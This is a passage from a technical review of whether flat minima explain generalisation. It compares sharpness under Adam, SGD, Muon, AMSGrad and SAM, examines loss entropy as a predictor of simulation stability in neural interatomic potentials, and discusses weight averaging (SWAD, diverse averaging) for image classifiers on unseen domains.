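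The second problem was to recover a low-rank matrix, one built from a few underlying patterns, using linear networks of two and five layers. A low trace favours low-rank solutions here, but a low sum of square roots doesn't necessarily favour them. As predicted, Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD but a higher trace. It also had a higher test error despite a similar training error.

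Neither kind of flatness is better in general. Adam's helps when the solution involves only a few individual weights, and SGD's helps when the solution is simple in a way that doesn't correspond to individual weights. It is unclear which case is closer to a real image or language network, and both experiments added artificial noise to the targets.

### Batch size and β₂

Cattaneo and Shigida find that Adam can also favour sharper regions, depending on its settings and the batch size. They replace Adam, whose step depends on all past gradients, with an algorithm whose step depends only on the current weights and includes a correction term. The correction acts roughly like a penalty or a reward on ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For small ρ, ρ‖g‖₁ is the largest rise in loss from moving every weight by at most ρ.

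With full-batch gradients, the strength of the penalty is proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

At the default settings this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means Adam is biased towards sharper regions. Lowering β₂ to 0.95 gives −10, and setting β₂ equal to β₁ gives zero.

Mini-batch noise has the opposite effect. Its strength depends on the simple noise scale, which is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size equals this scale, the noise is as strong as the average gradient.

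With β₁ fixed at 0.9, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that the effect of β₂ reverses when the batch size is about twice the noise scale. With much smaller batches, raising β₂ should lead to flatter regions, so the default of 0.999 is reasonable. With much larger batches, raising it should lead to sharper regions, so β₂ should be close to β₁.

The calculation is approximate because it replaces the weights' individual noise ratios with a single average and leaves out three of the five noise terms, which are small or have no clear direction. The result is therefore a prediction about direction, not about exact settings.

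Their experiments match the predicted direction. They trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. Larger values of β₂ mostly improved its best validation score with small batches, and the pattern gradually reversed as the batches grew. They found the same reversal in both validation loss and sharpness when they trained a 280-million-weight model with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens, comparing two batch sizes at one peak learning rate.

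However, ‖g‖₁ measures slope, not curvature, so a lower value at the end of a run may only mean that the weights are closer to the bottom of their valley.

The different time scales help to explain why Li and colleagues found that Adam reduces sharpness, while the full-batch theory implies the opposite. Cattaneo and Shigida's approximation holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the drift that Li and colleagues describe takes steps proportional to 1/η². At η = 0.001, these are on the order of a thousand and a million steps. The slow drift also depends on gradient noise, which full-batch training lacks.

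### Direct comparisons of SGD and Adam

Ahmed and colleagues measured the trace of the Hessian and their Fisher-based sharpness in small networks trained with SGD and Adam. The results below are for batches of 128 and average three runs where available. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and optimiser | Test accuracy | Trace | Fisher-based sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.1% | 24.6 | 12,285 |
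| MNIST, Adam | 98.0% | 7.8 | 3,895 |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 80.3% | 826 | 386,247 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 79.4% | 1,158 | 226,738 |

On CIFAR-10, Adam's network is 40% sharper than SGD's by trace but 41% flatter by the Fisher-based measure. It is also slightly less accurate, so the trace ranking is the one that fits the flat-minima idea. On MNIST, Adam's network is about three times flatter by both measures, with almost the same accuracy.

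The agreement on MNIST is weak evidence, because the Fisher-based figure is about 500 times the trace for both networks. This would happen if the constant that Ahmed and colleagues add before dividing were much larger than the Fisher entries, in which case the two measures would contain the same information.

Learning rate probably matters more than the choice of optimiser in these results. For SGD on CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the Fisher-based sharpness from about 1.18 million to 95,000, a much larger change than the difference between SGD and Adam. The flattest of these networks was also the least accurate, at 60.9%, because training was unstable at that rate. Comparing optimisers at one learning rate each therefore cannot establish which finds flatter minima.

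### Muon beyond the stability limit

Adam scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon computes the step for a whole weight matrix at once. Muon keeps a momentum matrix M with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V give pairs of output and input directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ measure how strongly M acts along each pair. Muon drops Σ and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ, so the step has the same size along every pair. In practice, a few matrix multiplications approximate UVᵀ well enough.

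Čović and colleagues tested whether the threshold that limits Adam also limits Muon. They trained a network with five hidden layers on the full set of 1,600 CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs, without weight decay. Muon's preconditioned sharpness rose above the threshold, but training did not diverge. After convergence, the raw top eigenvalue fell rapidly under Muon but levelled off under Adam and RMSProp (roughly, Adam without momentum).

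They suggest that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the steepest directions of the preconditioned Hessian, but they did not test this. A simpler contributing factor may be that Muon's steps have a fixed size in each singular direction. If M has singular values of 10 and 0.01, Muon's preconditioner multiplies the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 100. The second multiplier makes preconditioned sharpness look very high, although the step in that direction is still only about η. The usual instability requires oscillations to keep growing by a constant factor, which cannot happen with steps of fixed size. Preconditioned sharpness may therefore be the wrong measure of stability for Muon.

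Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about alignment in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*. They trained a 124-million-weight language model with Adam and with Muon, using tuned learning rates, and measured the curvature along every step. At the same validation loss, the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. The two optimisers' steps were about equally long and gained about as much from following the gradient, so Muon's lower curvature accounted for most of its faster progress.

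The bowl L = ½(100x² + y²) shows how this can happen. At (1, 1), the gradient is (100, 1), and the curvature along it is almost 100. The curvature along a step that moves equally far in x and y is only 50.5. Wang and colleagues proved that Muon has a similar advantage over plain gradient descent for a class of quadratic problems in which the gradient points mainly along the steep directions. Their result is about the path Muon takes, and does not show that its final weights are flatter.

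### Muon's sharpness and generalisation

Čović and colleagues also measured sharpness at the end of training. They tuned each optimiser on CIFAR-10, then trained a convolutional network 64 times with each, using either a fixed learning rate or a linearly decaying one. The generalisation gap in the table is training accuracy minus validation accuracy. Adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation in proportion to the size of the weights, and the figures are in hundredths.

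| Learning rate | Optimiser | Validation accuracy | Gap (points) | Top eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 90% | 7 | 69 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | SGD | 80% | 7 | 62 | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 87% | 4 | 134 | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon | 94% | 6 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Decaying | SGD | 92% | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 92% | 7 | 105 | 0.56 |

With a fixed learning rate, sharper runs of the same optimiser tended to have larger gaps. The gap's correlation with adaptive sharpness was between 0.45 and 0.69, so adaptive sharpness accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in the gap. The correlation with the raw top eigenvalue was weaker, between 0.27 and 0.49.

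Sharpness did not predict which optimiser generalised best. With a fixed learning rate, Adam had the smallest generalisation gap but more than twice Muon's adaptive sharpness. With a decaying learning rate, Muon had the highest adaptive sharpness of the three and the highest accuracy. SGD and Adam had the same accuracy, although Adam's top eigenvalue was 35 times higher. Some of the differences in raw curvature may come from the size of the weights, since this version of Muon resets the norm of each weight matrix at every step.

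The correlation within each optimiser also disappeared when the learning rate decayed, the setting that gave the better networks. The gap then varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so there was little for sharpness to predict, which weakens this evidence against flatness. But the correlation under a fixed rate could have another explanation, because a run that happens to stop far up the side of its valley may have both higher adaptive sharpness and lower validation accuracy.

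## A test of extrapolation in interatomic potentials

Experiments in chemistry suggest that AMSGrad can lead to flatter minima, although the stability limit gives no reason to expect this. In *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials*, Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023) trained networks to simulate a molecule, with and without AMSGrad, weight averaging and a kind of rescaling. They measured each network's flatness, then timed how long its simulations stayed realistic at temperatures far above those in the training data.

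### Why simulations leave the training data

A neural interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy E of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The force on each atom is the rate at which the energy falls as that atom moves, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ. A simulation program computes the forces, uses Newton's laws to move every atom forward in time by one or two femtoseconds (1 fs = 10⁻¹⁵ s), and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations that are far too slow to run at every step.

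Researchers usually check a potential on held-out structures similar to the training data. A simulation is a harder test because the potential's predictions determine which structures come next. An error in a predicted force changes an atom's velocity and then its position. This can produce a structure unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be less accurate. Higher temperatures make this more likely because atoms move further from their resting positions. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that large simulations often explore regions that the training set covers poorly.

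A low error on familiar structures can't rule out such failures. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) proves that a potential can match every training energy and force exactly and have a tiny test error, yet produce simulations that stay far from the correct distribution for an extremely long time. In this construction, the errors lie in a region that contains almost no test structures.

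### The 3BPA experiment

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda used 3BPA, a drug-like molecule with 27 atoms. It is a common test of extrapolation because it is flexible and takes on more of its possible shapes at higher temperatures (Zhu, Batzner and colleagues, 2022, *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*). The full training set was 500 structures from simulations at 300 K, about room temperature. The test sets came from 300 K, 600 K and 1200 K.

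The test involved training two types of network, NequIP and MACE. Both pass messages between neighbouring atoms, and both guarantee that rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. In MACE, each message can also combine information from several neighbours at once.

They then ran 30 simulations with each network at 1600 K, for up to 6 picoseconds (6,000 steps). They counted a run as failed once the distance between two bonded atoms exceeded 2 Å, since broken bonds were the main problem they saw. Only 36 of the 390 NequIP runs lasted the full 6 picoseconds. The temperature took about 2 picoseconds to settle, so many runs failed while the molecule was still warming up. This test shows only whether the molecule holds together, so a run that passes can still be inaccurate.

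Overfitting to errors in the training data did not seem to be the problem. Networks trained on forces with added random noise did not memorise it, and their errors against the true forces were well below the noise level.

Among published potentials, those with a higher test error at 300 K generally had errors that rose faster with temperature. The exceptions were two potentials pretrained on 8.9 million other structures, which extrapolated better than the rest. But among NequIP and MACE networks with nearly equal 300 K errors, Vita and Schwalbe-Koda found no clear link between that error and time to failure. They therefore looked for a measure of flatness that could distinguish such networks using only the training data.

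### Loss entropy

The measure they chose is loss entropy. They moved each network's weights along 20 perpendicular random directions, using filter normalisation to allow for the sizes of the weights. At each distance t, they averaged the training loss over the 20 directions to get ℓ̄(t), and then computed

S(T) = k log[Σₜ exp(−ℓ̄(t)/kT)],

with k = 1. T is a tolerance for error, named after temperature by analogy with physics. A distance at which the loss is far below T adds almost 1 to the sum, and one at which it is far above T adds almost nothing. S is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of sampled distances at which the network still works, and a higher value should mean a flatter minimum.

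They computed this separately for energies, with a tolerance of 4 meV per atom, and for forces, with a tolerance of 40 meV/Å. They then combined the two as

S = 0.2·S_energy + 0.8·S_force.

The idea comes from statistical physics. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a related quantity, local entropy, which favours weights surrounded by exponentially many other low-loss solutions. Loss entropy is a much cruder version because it averages over 20 lines instead of measuring a volume.

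Suppose the average force error is 10 meV/Å at the trained weights, 50 at a distance of 0.1 on either side, and 130 at a distance of 0.2. The force entropy over these five points is 0.36. For a flatter network with errors of 10, 30 and 70 at the same points, it is 0.73. But if every error in the flatter network were 15 meV/Å higher, its entropy would fall by 15/40, to 0.35, even though its curve would have the same shape.

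Loss entropy therefore depends on how low the loss is as well as how flat it is. Lowering the force error by 4 meV/Å everywhere raises S by 0.08, which is as large as some of the differences in the study. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda found that the ranking of the networks hardly changed for tolerances near the ones they chose, but this doesn't separate the effect of a lower loss from that of a flatter one.

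### Rescaling the predicted energies

In this study, "rescaling" applies to the predicted energies. A typical version converts the raw output zᵢ for each atom into an energy Eᵢ = σzᵢ + μ, with fixed constants σ and μ, so that the network only has to output numbers of moderate size. This changes the energies that a given set of weights predicts, whereas the weight rescaling discussed earlier leaves a network's outputs the same.

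Energy rescaling had the largest effect of any change to the training set-up. In two NequIP networks with otherwise identical settings, it raised the mean time to failure from 1.65 to 2.34 picoseconds and the loss entropy from −0.84 to 1.49. In MACE, all 30 runs without rescaling failed after about 0.39 picoseconds, while the mean time to failure with rescaling was 2.53 picoseconds. The loss entropy rose from −0.11 to 2.11.

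The higher entropy could reflect either a better fit or a flatter minimum. In NequIP, the force entropy rose by 2.45, and lowering the force error by 98 meV/Å at every distance would have the same effect. Better training is also plausible. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) point out in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that the scale of the quantities in a network affects how well training works, even though Adam sets a separate step size for each weight.

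### AMSGrad and weight averaging

The table shows the mean time to failure in picoseconds and the force error on the 1200 K test set in meV/Å. All of these networks used energy rescaling.

| Network | Training method | Loss entropy | Time to failure | Force error at 1200 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP, 2 layers | Adam | 1.61 | 2.04 | 146.3 |
| NequIP, 2 layers | AMSGrad | 1.50 | 2.24 | 132.9 |
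| NequIP, 2 layers | Adam, EMA | 1.47 | 1.51 | 151.8 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | Adam | 2.11 | 2.97 | 98.8 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | AMSGrad | 2.34 | 3.62 | 85.2 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | Adam, EMA | 2.01 | 2.27 | 101.3 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | AMSGrad, EMA | 2.28 | 4.62 | 84.2 |
| MACE | Adam | 2.02 | 2.25 | 107.2 |
| MACE | AMSGrad | 2.08 | 2.71 | 87.3 |
| MACE | Adam, EMA | 1.97 | 2.13 | 109.1 |
| MACE | Adam, SWA and weight cycling | 2.16 | 2.68 | 109.8 |

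AMSGrad alone lengthened the simulation runs in all three comparisons, by 0.20, 0.65 and 0.46 picoseconds. Each gain is at most twice its standard error, so it could be noise between runs, though it is encouraging that all three are positive. AMSGrad also lowered the 1200 K force error by 9%, 14% and 19%. Loss entropy rose in the five-layer NequIP and in MACE but fell in the two-layer NequIP.

A lower effective learning rate could explain much of this. AMSGrad's steps can't grow back as the gradients shrink, so late in training it may act like Adam with a smaller learning rate. That would leave the weights closer to the bottom of their valley, with a lower loss and a higher entropy but the same curvature. AMSGrad did reach a lower 300 K force error in all three comparisons. Every network started from a learning rate of 0.005, so the experiment can't separate AMSGrad's effect from that of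 a smaller learning rate.

EMA alone lowered the entropy and shortened the runs in all three comparisons, although the difference in MACE was tiny. This is surprising because averaging weights usually cancels noise and lowers the loss. But EMA is not always harmful. In the five-layer NequIP, adding it to AMSGrad lengthened the mean run from 3.62 to 4.62 picoseconds, the longest in the study, even though the entropy fell slightly.

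Vita and Schwalbe-Koda tested SWA only in MACE, where they combined it with weight cycling, which changes the coefficients of the energy and force terms in the loss during training. They give the example of switching the energy-to-force ratio from 1:10 to 1000:1. The combination raised the entropy by 0.14 and the time to failure by 0.43 picoseconds, although the force errors were slightly higher at every temperature. They credit SWA with flattening the landscape "by design", but they did not test either technique alone. Greater emphasis on energies late in training could also explain why the energy entropy rose from 0.28 to 0.55.

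### How well entropy predicted stability

The study's tables give the entropy, force errors and time to failure for ten distinct networks of each type. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Below, a positive value means that higher entropy or lower error went with longer runs.

| | Loss entropy | Force error at 300 K | Force error at 1200 K |
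|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MACE | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Loss entropy predicted stability in NequIP, but so did the ordinary 300 K test error, which is much easier to compute. The 1200 K error predicted it even better, but it requires high-temperature data that researchers often lack. With ten networks, correlations below about 0.65 can easily arise by chance, so none of the MACE correlations is reliable.

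Much of the NequIP correlation comes from the number of layers. With AMSGrad and EMA on, going from two to five layers raised the entropy from 1.51 to 2.28 and the time to failure from 1.96 to 4.62 picoseconds, and lowered the 1200 K force error from 138.9 to 84.2 meV/Å. A deeper network can also represent more complicated functions, so these results don't show that flatness caused the improvement.

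In the two-layer comparison of Adam and AMSGrad, the change in combined entropy depends on how energies and forces are weighted. AMSGrad raised the energy entropy from 0.13 to 0.35 but lowered the force entropy from 1.98 to 1.78. The combined entropy fell with the energy weight of 0.2 used in the comparison, but with a weight above about 0.48 it would have risen along with stability.

Loss entropy failed most clearly as a predictor of stability when MACE's symmetry order L changed. L controls how much directional detail the network uses. As it went from 0 to 3, the mean times to failure were 0.39, 0.89, 3.42 and 1.72 picoseconds, and the entropies were 1.73, 2.42, 2.06 and 2.04. The network with the highest entropy failed after only 0.89 picoseconds on average. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda suspect that filter normalisation stops being comparable when L changes, because the number of weights in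 some filters also changes. If so, loss entropy isn't reliable for comparing different architectures, which is one of the uses they propose for it.

Loss entropy did better across MACE models that differ in how many neighbours each message combines. The simplest model had higher loss entropy than the middle one, and its simulations lasted slightly longer (1.92 against 1.72 picoseconds) even though its force error at 1200 K was twice as large. But the difference in duration is smaller than its standard error.

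They also tested the shifted-loss argument by plotting the loss of a five-layer NequIP network on the 600 K and 1200 K data. The energy loss shifted sideways as well as upwards, but the force loss shifted only upwards. This is a problem for the argument, because forces move the atoms in a simulation, and an upward shift raises the loss of flat and sharp networks alike. They suggest that errors in the energies carry over to the forces, which are gradients of the energy.

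Networks with higher loss entropy also tended to improve faster when retrained on more data (25, 125, 250 and 500 structures), though the trend was less clear in MACE. For example, the 1200 K force error of the five-layer NequIP fell from 239.6 to 85.2 meV/Å with AMSGrad and from 233.4 to 98.8 meV/Å without it. This is not independent evidence that flatness helps extrapolation, because the rate of improvement was calculated partly from errors on the high-temperature test sets.

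### Differences between training runs

Neural networks start from random weights, so training the same network twice gives different results. The study's error bars leave out this variation. They cover only the 30 simulations of each network, and apparently only one network was trained per setting.

However, three settings appear in the tables twice under different names, which gives a rough idea of its size:

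- A two-layer NequIP with AMSGrad and EMA lasted 2.84 picoseconds in one entry and 1.96 in the other, with entropies of 1.57 and 1.51.
- A MACE network with AMSGrad, EMA, SWA and weight cycling lasted 2.53 picoseconds in one entry and 1.72 in the other, with entropies of 2.11 and 2.04.
- A MACE network with plain Adam lasted 1.94 picoseconds in one entry and 2.25 in the other, with an entropy of 2.02 in both.

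The two figures for plain Adam differ by about one standard error, and their equal entropies suggest that both describe the same trained network, simulated twice. Compared with the lower figure, EMA alone would have slightly lengthened the MACE runs instead of shortening them.

Noise between simulations is unlikely to explain the two larger gaps, since each is about three times its standard error. Training time could explain them, because some networks trained for 12 hours longer than others. Both gaps are larger than any gain from AMSGrad alone or from SWA with weight cycling. The entropies in these two pairs also differ by about as much as AMSGrad raised the entropy in MACE.

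Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the random start matters. They trained ten NequIP networks on 3BPA that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks' force predictions differed more from one another at higher temperatures, so results from one network per setting are especially weak evidence about extrapolation.

The study also covers only one molecule, and no experiment changed flatness while keeping accuracy fixed. A network that fits its data better could have both a higher entropy and longer runs without one causing the other.

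### Training potentials with SAM

SAM is a better test of cause and effect because it is designed to lower sharpness. In *Allegro-Legato*, Ibayashi, Razakh and colleagues (2023) applied SAM to Allegro, a fast potential in which each atom's energy depends only on its near neighbours. They trained the model on 4,500 configurations of liquid ammonia, each with 432 atoms.

They were mainly interested in large simulations. More atoms mean more chances for a badly predicted force, and one such force can cause a collision that spreads through the whole system within a few steps. They warmed the ammonia to 200 K and then switched off the thermostat, because it can hide unrealistic predictions. For each system size, they averaged the time to failure over more than ten runs.

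| | Allegro | Allegro with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before failure, 27,648 atoms | 5,500 | 14,600 |
| Time to failure for N atoms, proportional to | N^−0.29 | N^−0.14 |
| Sharpness | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| Training time (hours) | 11.1 | 13.6 |

SAM more than doubled the length of the largest simulations and made stability depend less on the number of atoms. According to the fitted formulas, going from 432 to 27,648 atoms cuts the time to failure by about 70% for ordinary Allegro and 44% with SAM. Training with SAM took only 22% longer, because it needed fewer epochs.

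The network trained with SAM remained stable for much longer, even though its force error on ordinary structures was about 8% higher. This makes the result more convincing, because a better fit to familiar data can't explain the added stability. It could still explain the AMSGrad result.

There are still a few problems:

- Ibayashi and colleagues chose SAM's neighbourhood size ρ by training six networks and keeping the one that lasted longest in a small simulation. It lasted 8,480 steps, while the other five lasted between 3,780 and 6,420. The best of six may owe some of its advantage to a lucky training run.
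- They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss among 1,000 random changes to the weights, without adjusting for the sizes of the weights. With over 130,000 weights, random changes rarely point in the steepest direction.
- The simulations were not hotter than the training data by design, as they were for 3BPA. They test whether rare errors build up over a long run more than whether the network can handle new conditions.

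An earlier study from the same group comes closer to testing extrapolation. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Robust Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, Ibayashi, Nomura and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on 300 K data and measured their energy errors, in eV per atom, at 900 K.

| Network | Silicon carbide, AdamW | Silicon carbide, SAM | Silica glass, AdamW | Silica glass, SAM |
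|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 1.957 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.204 |
| SchNet | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.011 |
| MEGNet | 19.17 | 0.447 | 0.055 | 0.169 |

In silicon carbide, a crystal, SAM lowered the error of all three networks. Two of them had failed badly without SAM and improved hugely, while SchNet, which already worked well, barely improved. In silica glass, SAM roughly tripled the error of two networks and greatly lowered that of the third. The researchers suggest that the rough energy landscape of glass may favour sharper solutions. These results don't show that SAM reliably improves extrapolation to higher temperatures.

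### Current practice

More recent work attributes better stability mainly to training data and architecture. *Regularity Priors for the Linear Atomic Cluster Expansion* (2026) says that foundation potentials, which cover a wide range of materials, owe their unprecedented stability primarily to enormous training sets and careful design. Maheshwari, Ock and colleagues (2025) compared a potential trained only on small molecules with one pretrained on a large, separate dataset. Both had force errors of about 5 meV/Å, but the pretrained one was much more stable. This agrees with the exceptions that Vita and Schwalbe-Koda found among published potentials.

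Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe Adam and its variants as the standard optimisers, even for foundation potentials, but still recommend attending to energy shifts and scales. Energy rescaling is therefore a well-established way to make training work, whether or not it leads to flatter minima.

The standard for stability has also risen. Nanowerk (2026) reports a force field that stayed stable through 50 simulations of 10 nanoseconds each, including simulations of flexible molecules such as aspirin. Each run was more than 1,600 times as long as the 3BPA limit of 6 picoseconds, though the conditions differed. Half a picosecond at 1600 K may not predict much about runs of that length.

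Extrapolation remains a risk even for foundation potentials. *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials* (2026) warns that users can't detect it from a single network's predictions. The usual remedy is to train several networks and compare their predictions, but Kurniawan and colleagues found that the disagreement between networks can level off or shrink as the errors grow. A warning sign that needs only the training data, as loss entropy does, would be valuable if it proved reliable.

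Other researchers test the predicted energy surface itself. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a potential conserves energy during a simulation. Among potentials that pass, test errors are a better guide to how well they predict physical properties. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) uses the smoothness of the energy surface to guide the choice of architecture. Smoothness here describes how the energy changes as the atoms move, which is different from flatness with respect to the network's weights.

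## Image classifiers on unseen domains

Image classification tests of extrapolation are larger than the molecular studies and use repeated runs and a shared protocol. Suppose a network learns to recognise dogs, horses and five other classes in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then label sketches of the same classes. A sketch has no colour and little texture, so a network that relied on brown fur to recognise horses will fail. Researchers call each style a domain, and use "domain generalisation" to mean doing well on a domain absent from training.

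The standard benchmark is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. Researchers mostly use five of its image collections. PACS, the source of the example above, has 9,991 images, while DomainNet has 586,575 in 345 classes. Researchers hold out each domain in turn and train the network on the others. They choose settings using a fifth of the training images, set aside for validation, so the unseen domain does not influence the choice. Most studies start from a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

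Many specialised methods seemed unnecessary on the benchmark. Ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 63.3% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 64.5% for CORAL, a strong method that matches feature statistics across domains.

### Averaging at every step

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted weight averaging to the DomainBed benchmark. SWA usually saves weights every few epochs, but DomainBed runs are short (under two epochs on DomainNet), which leaves few sets of weights to average. Models also overfit quickly on the smaller datasets. On PACS, ordinary training reached its best accuracy in under six epochs.

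SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely, works as follows:

1. Train at a constant learning rate and track the loss on validation images.
2. Start averaging when the validation loss first stops falling.
3. Add the current weights to the average after every training step.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed well above its value at the start of averaging (30% above on most datasets) for six measurements in a row.

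Choosing when to average improved accuracy more than averaging at every step did. On PACS and VLCS, another of the five collections, SWA with a constant learning rate had an average accuracy of 81.6% on unseen domains. Averaging at every step over the same fixed period raised this to 81.7%, while choosing the period from the validation loss but saving weights only every 100 steps raised it to 82.2%. SWAD, which does both, reached 83.0%. Part of its advantage over SWA therefore comes from leaving out overfitted weights, which would help whether or not the result is flatter.

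### A flatness bound for new domains

Cha and colleagues justify SWAD with a theorem. With high probability,

loss on the new domain < R + ½D + C.

R is the highest training loss within a distance γ of the trained weights, so it is low when the minimum is both low and flat. D is the average divergence between the training domains and the new one. The divergence between two domains is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of images under the two. C accounts for the limited number of training images.

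The theorem gives a reason to try flat minima, but D and C are too large for it to guarantee anything about a real network. Sketches and photographs rarely look alike, so the set of all sketch-like images has a probability near 1 in the sketch domain and near 0 in the photograph domain. If every training domain is that different from the new one, D is almost 2. ½D alone is then almost 1, and the loss in the theorem can't exceed 1 anyway.

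C is much larger. It grows with the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the space of possible weights. For a network with 23 million weights and the roughly 6,000 training images in PACS, this part of C exceeds 60 even if γ is a third of the diameter of the space. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that C grows without limit as γ shrinks, and attribute this to a loose step in the proof. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for an image is the same in every domain.

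### SWAD's measured flatness and accuracy

Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS by moving the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and averaging the rise in loss. SWAD had the smallest rise in every comparison, on both training and unseen domains. SWA and SAM also found flatter solutions than ordinary training on average. The measure doesn't adjust for the size of the weights.

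They also plotted the loss on a plane through three checkpoints from one run. The average of the three was near the middle of a low-loss region, but this is weaker evidence because the average of three points always lies in the middle of their triangle.

The table shows mean accuracy on unseen domains across the five datasets.

| Training method | Alone | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 66.9% |
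| CORAL | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

SWA with ordinary training reached 65.6% accuracy. SWAD's lead over ordinary training is partly due to longer training, since Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on DomainNet. When they reran ordinary training with the extra steps, it averaged 64.2%. Compared with that baseline, SWAD gains 2.7 points instead of 3.6, and SAM gains 0.3.

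"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" also compares accuracy on familiar and unseen domains in PACS. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, added 1.0 points on familiar domains but lost 1.5 on the unseen one. SWAD added 1.1 points on familiar domains and 1.8 on the unseen one. The paper concludes that SWAD's benefit on new domains comes from flatness and not from better generalisation in the ordinary sense. But SAM, which also seeks flat minima, added 0.8 points on familiar domains and a statistically insignificant 0.2 on the unseen one.

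### Why flatness may not be the explanation

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that flatness doesn't explain why averaging succeeds on new domains. They point out that the bound adds flatness to divergence, so making a network flatter lowers the bound by the same amount however much the new domain differs from the old ones. Flattening the network therefore doesn't reduce the effect of the shift, and the bound gives no reason to expect averaging to help more on new domains than on familiar ones.

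Their experiments with SAM more directly challenge the idea that flatness explains accuracy on unseen domains. They trained networks on three domains of OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, and tested them on the fourth, which consists of art. On both the training domains and the unseen one, the network trained with SAM had about as low a Hessian trace as a network whose weights were averaged over an ordinary training run, but the averaged network was more accurate on the art.

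Averaging weights along a SAM run lowered the trace further but did not improve accuracy over averaging alone. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the combination often did best on familiar data. Ramé and colleagues also found that SAM did not help when they averaged networks from 20 separate runs. It raised the accuracy of a single network from 62.9% to 63.5%, but lowered that of the 20-network average from 67.3% to 66.7%.

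Adding SAM to averaging also lowered accuracy in the SWAD experiments, from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues did not tune SAM for the combination, which may have contributed to the drop. However, they did not tune CORAL either, and SWAD with CORAL was still more accurate than SWAD alone.

### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

Ramé and colleagues propose that averaging works because it cancels disagreements between networks. Suppose M networks come from training procedures with the same distribution of settings and random choices. For squared error, the expected error of their weight average on a new domain is

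bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov + O(Δ²),

averaged over the images in that domain. The terms are:

- **Bias** is the error left after averaging the predictions of all the networks that training could have produced.
- **Variance** is the typical squared distance of one network's prediction from that mean.
- **Covariance** measures how far two networks deviate from the mean in the same way.
- **Δ** is the largest distance between any network's weights and their average. It must be small for averaging weights to resemble averaging predictions.

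If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, averaging 20 networks reduces the combined contribution of the two terms from 1 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81. With a covariance of 0.4, it falls to 0.43. Adding more networks of the same kind cannot reduce the contribution below the covariance, so it helps more to make the networks diverse.

This account also explains why averaging should help more on unfamiliar images. Training pins down a network's predictions near its training examples but leaves them freer elsewhere. Ramé and colleagues derive this for very wide networks whose training images barely resemble one another. The variance on an image x is then approximately

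K(x, x) − Σ K(x, xₛ)²/λ,

where K measures the similarity of two images as the network processes them, the sum runs over the training images xₛ, and λ is each training image's similarity to itself. With K(x, x) and λ equal to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to one training image and none to the rest has a variance of 0.19. If the similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91.

Averaging can't reduce bias, however. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, colour predicts the label during training but the relationship reverses at test time. Networks that rely on colour then make the same mistake, so averaging them doesn't help, as Ramé and colleagues confirmed experimentally. In the DomainBed collections, by contrast, most of the shift is in how the images look.

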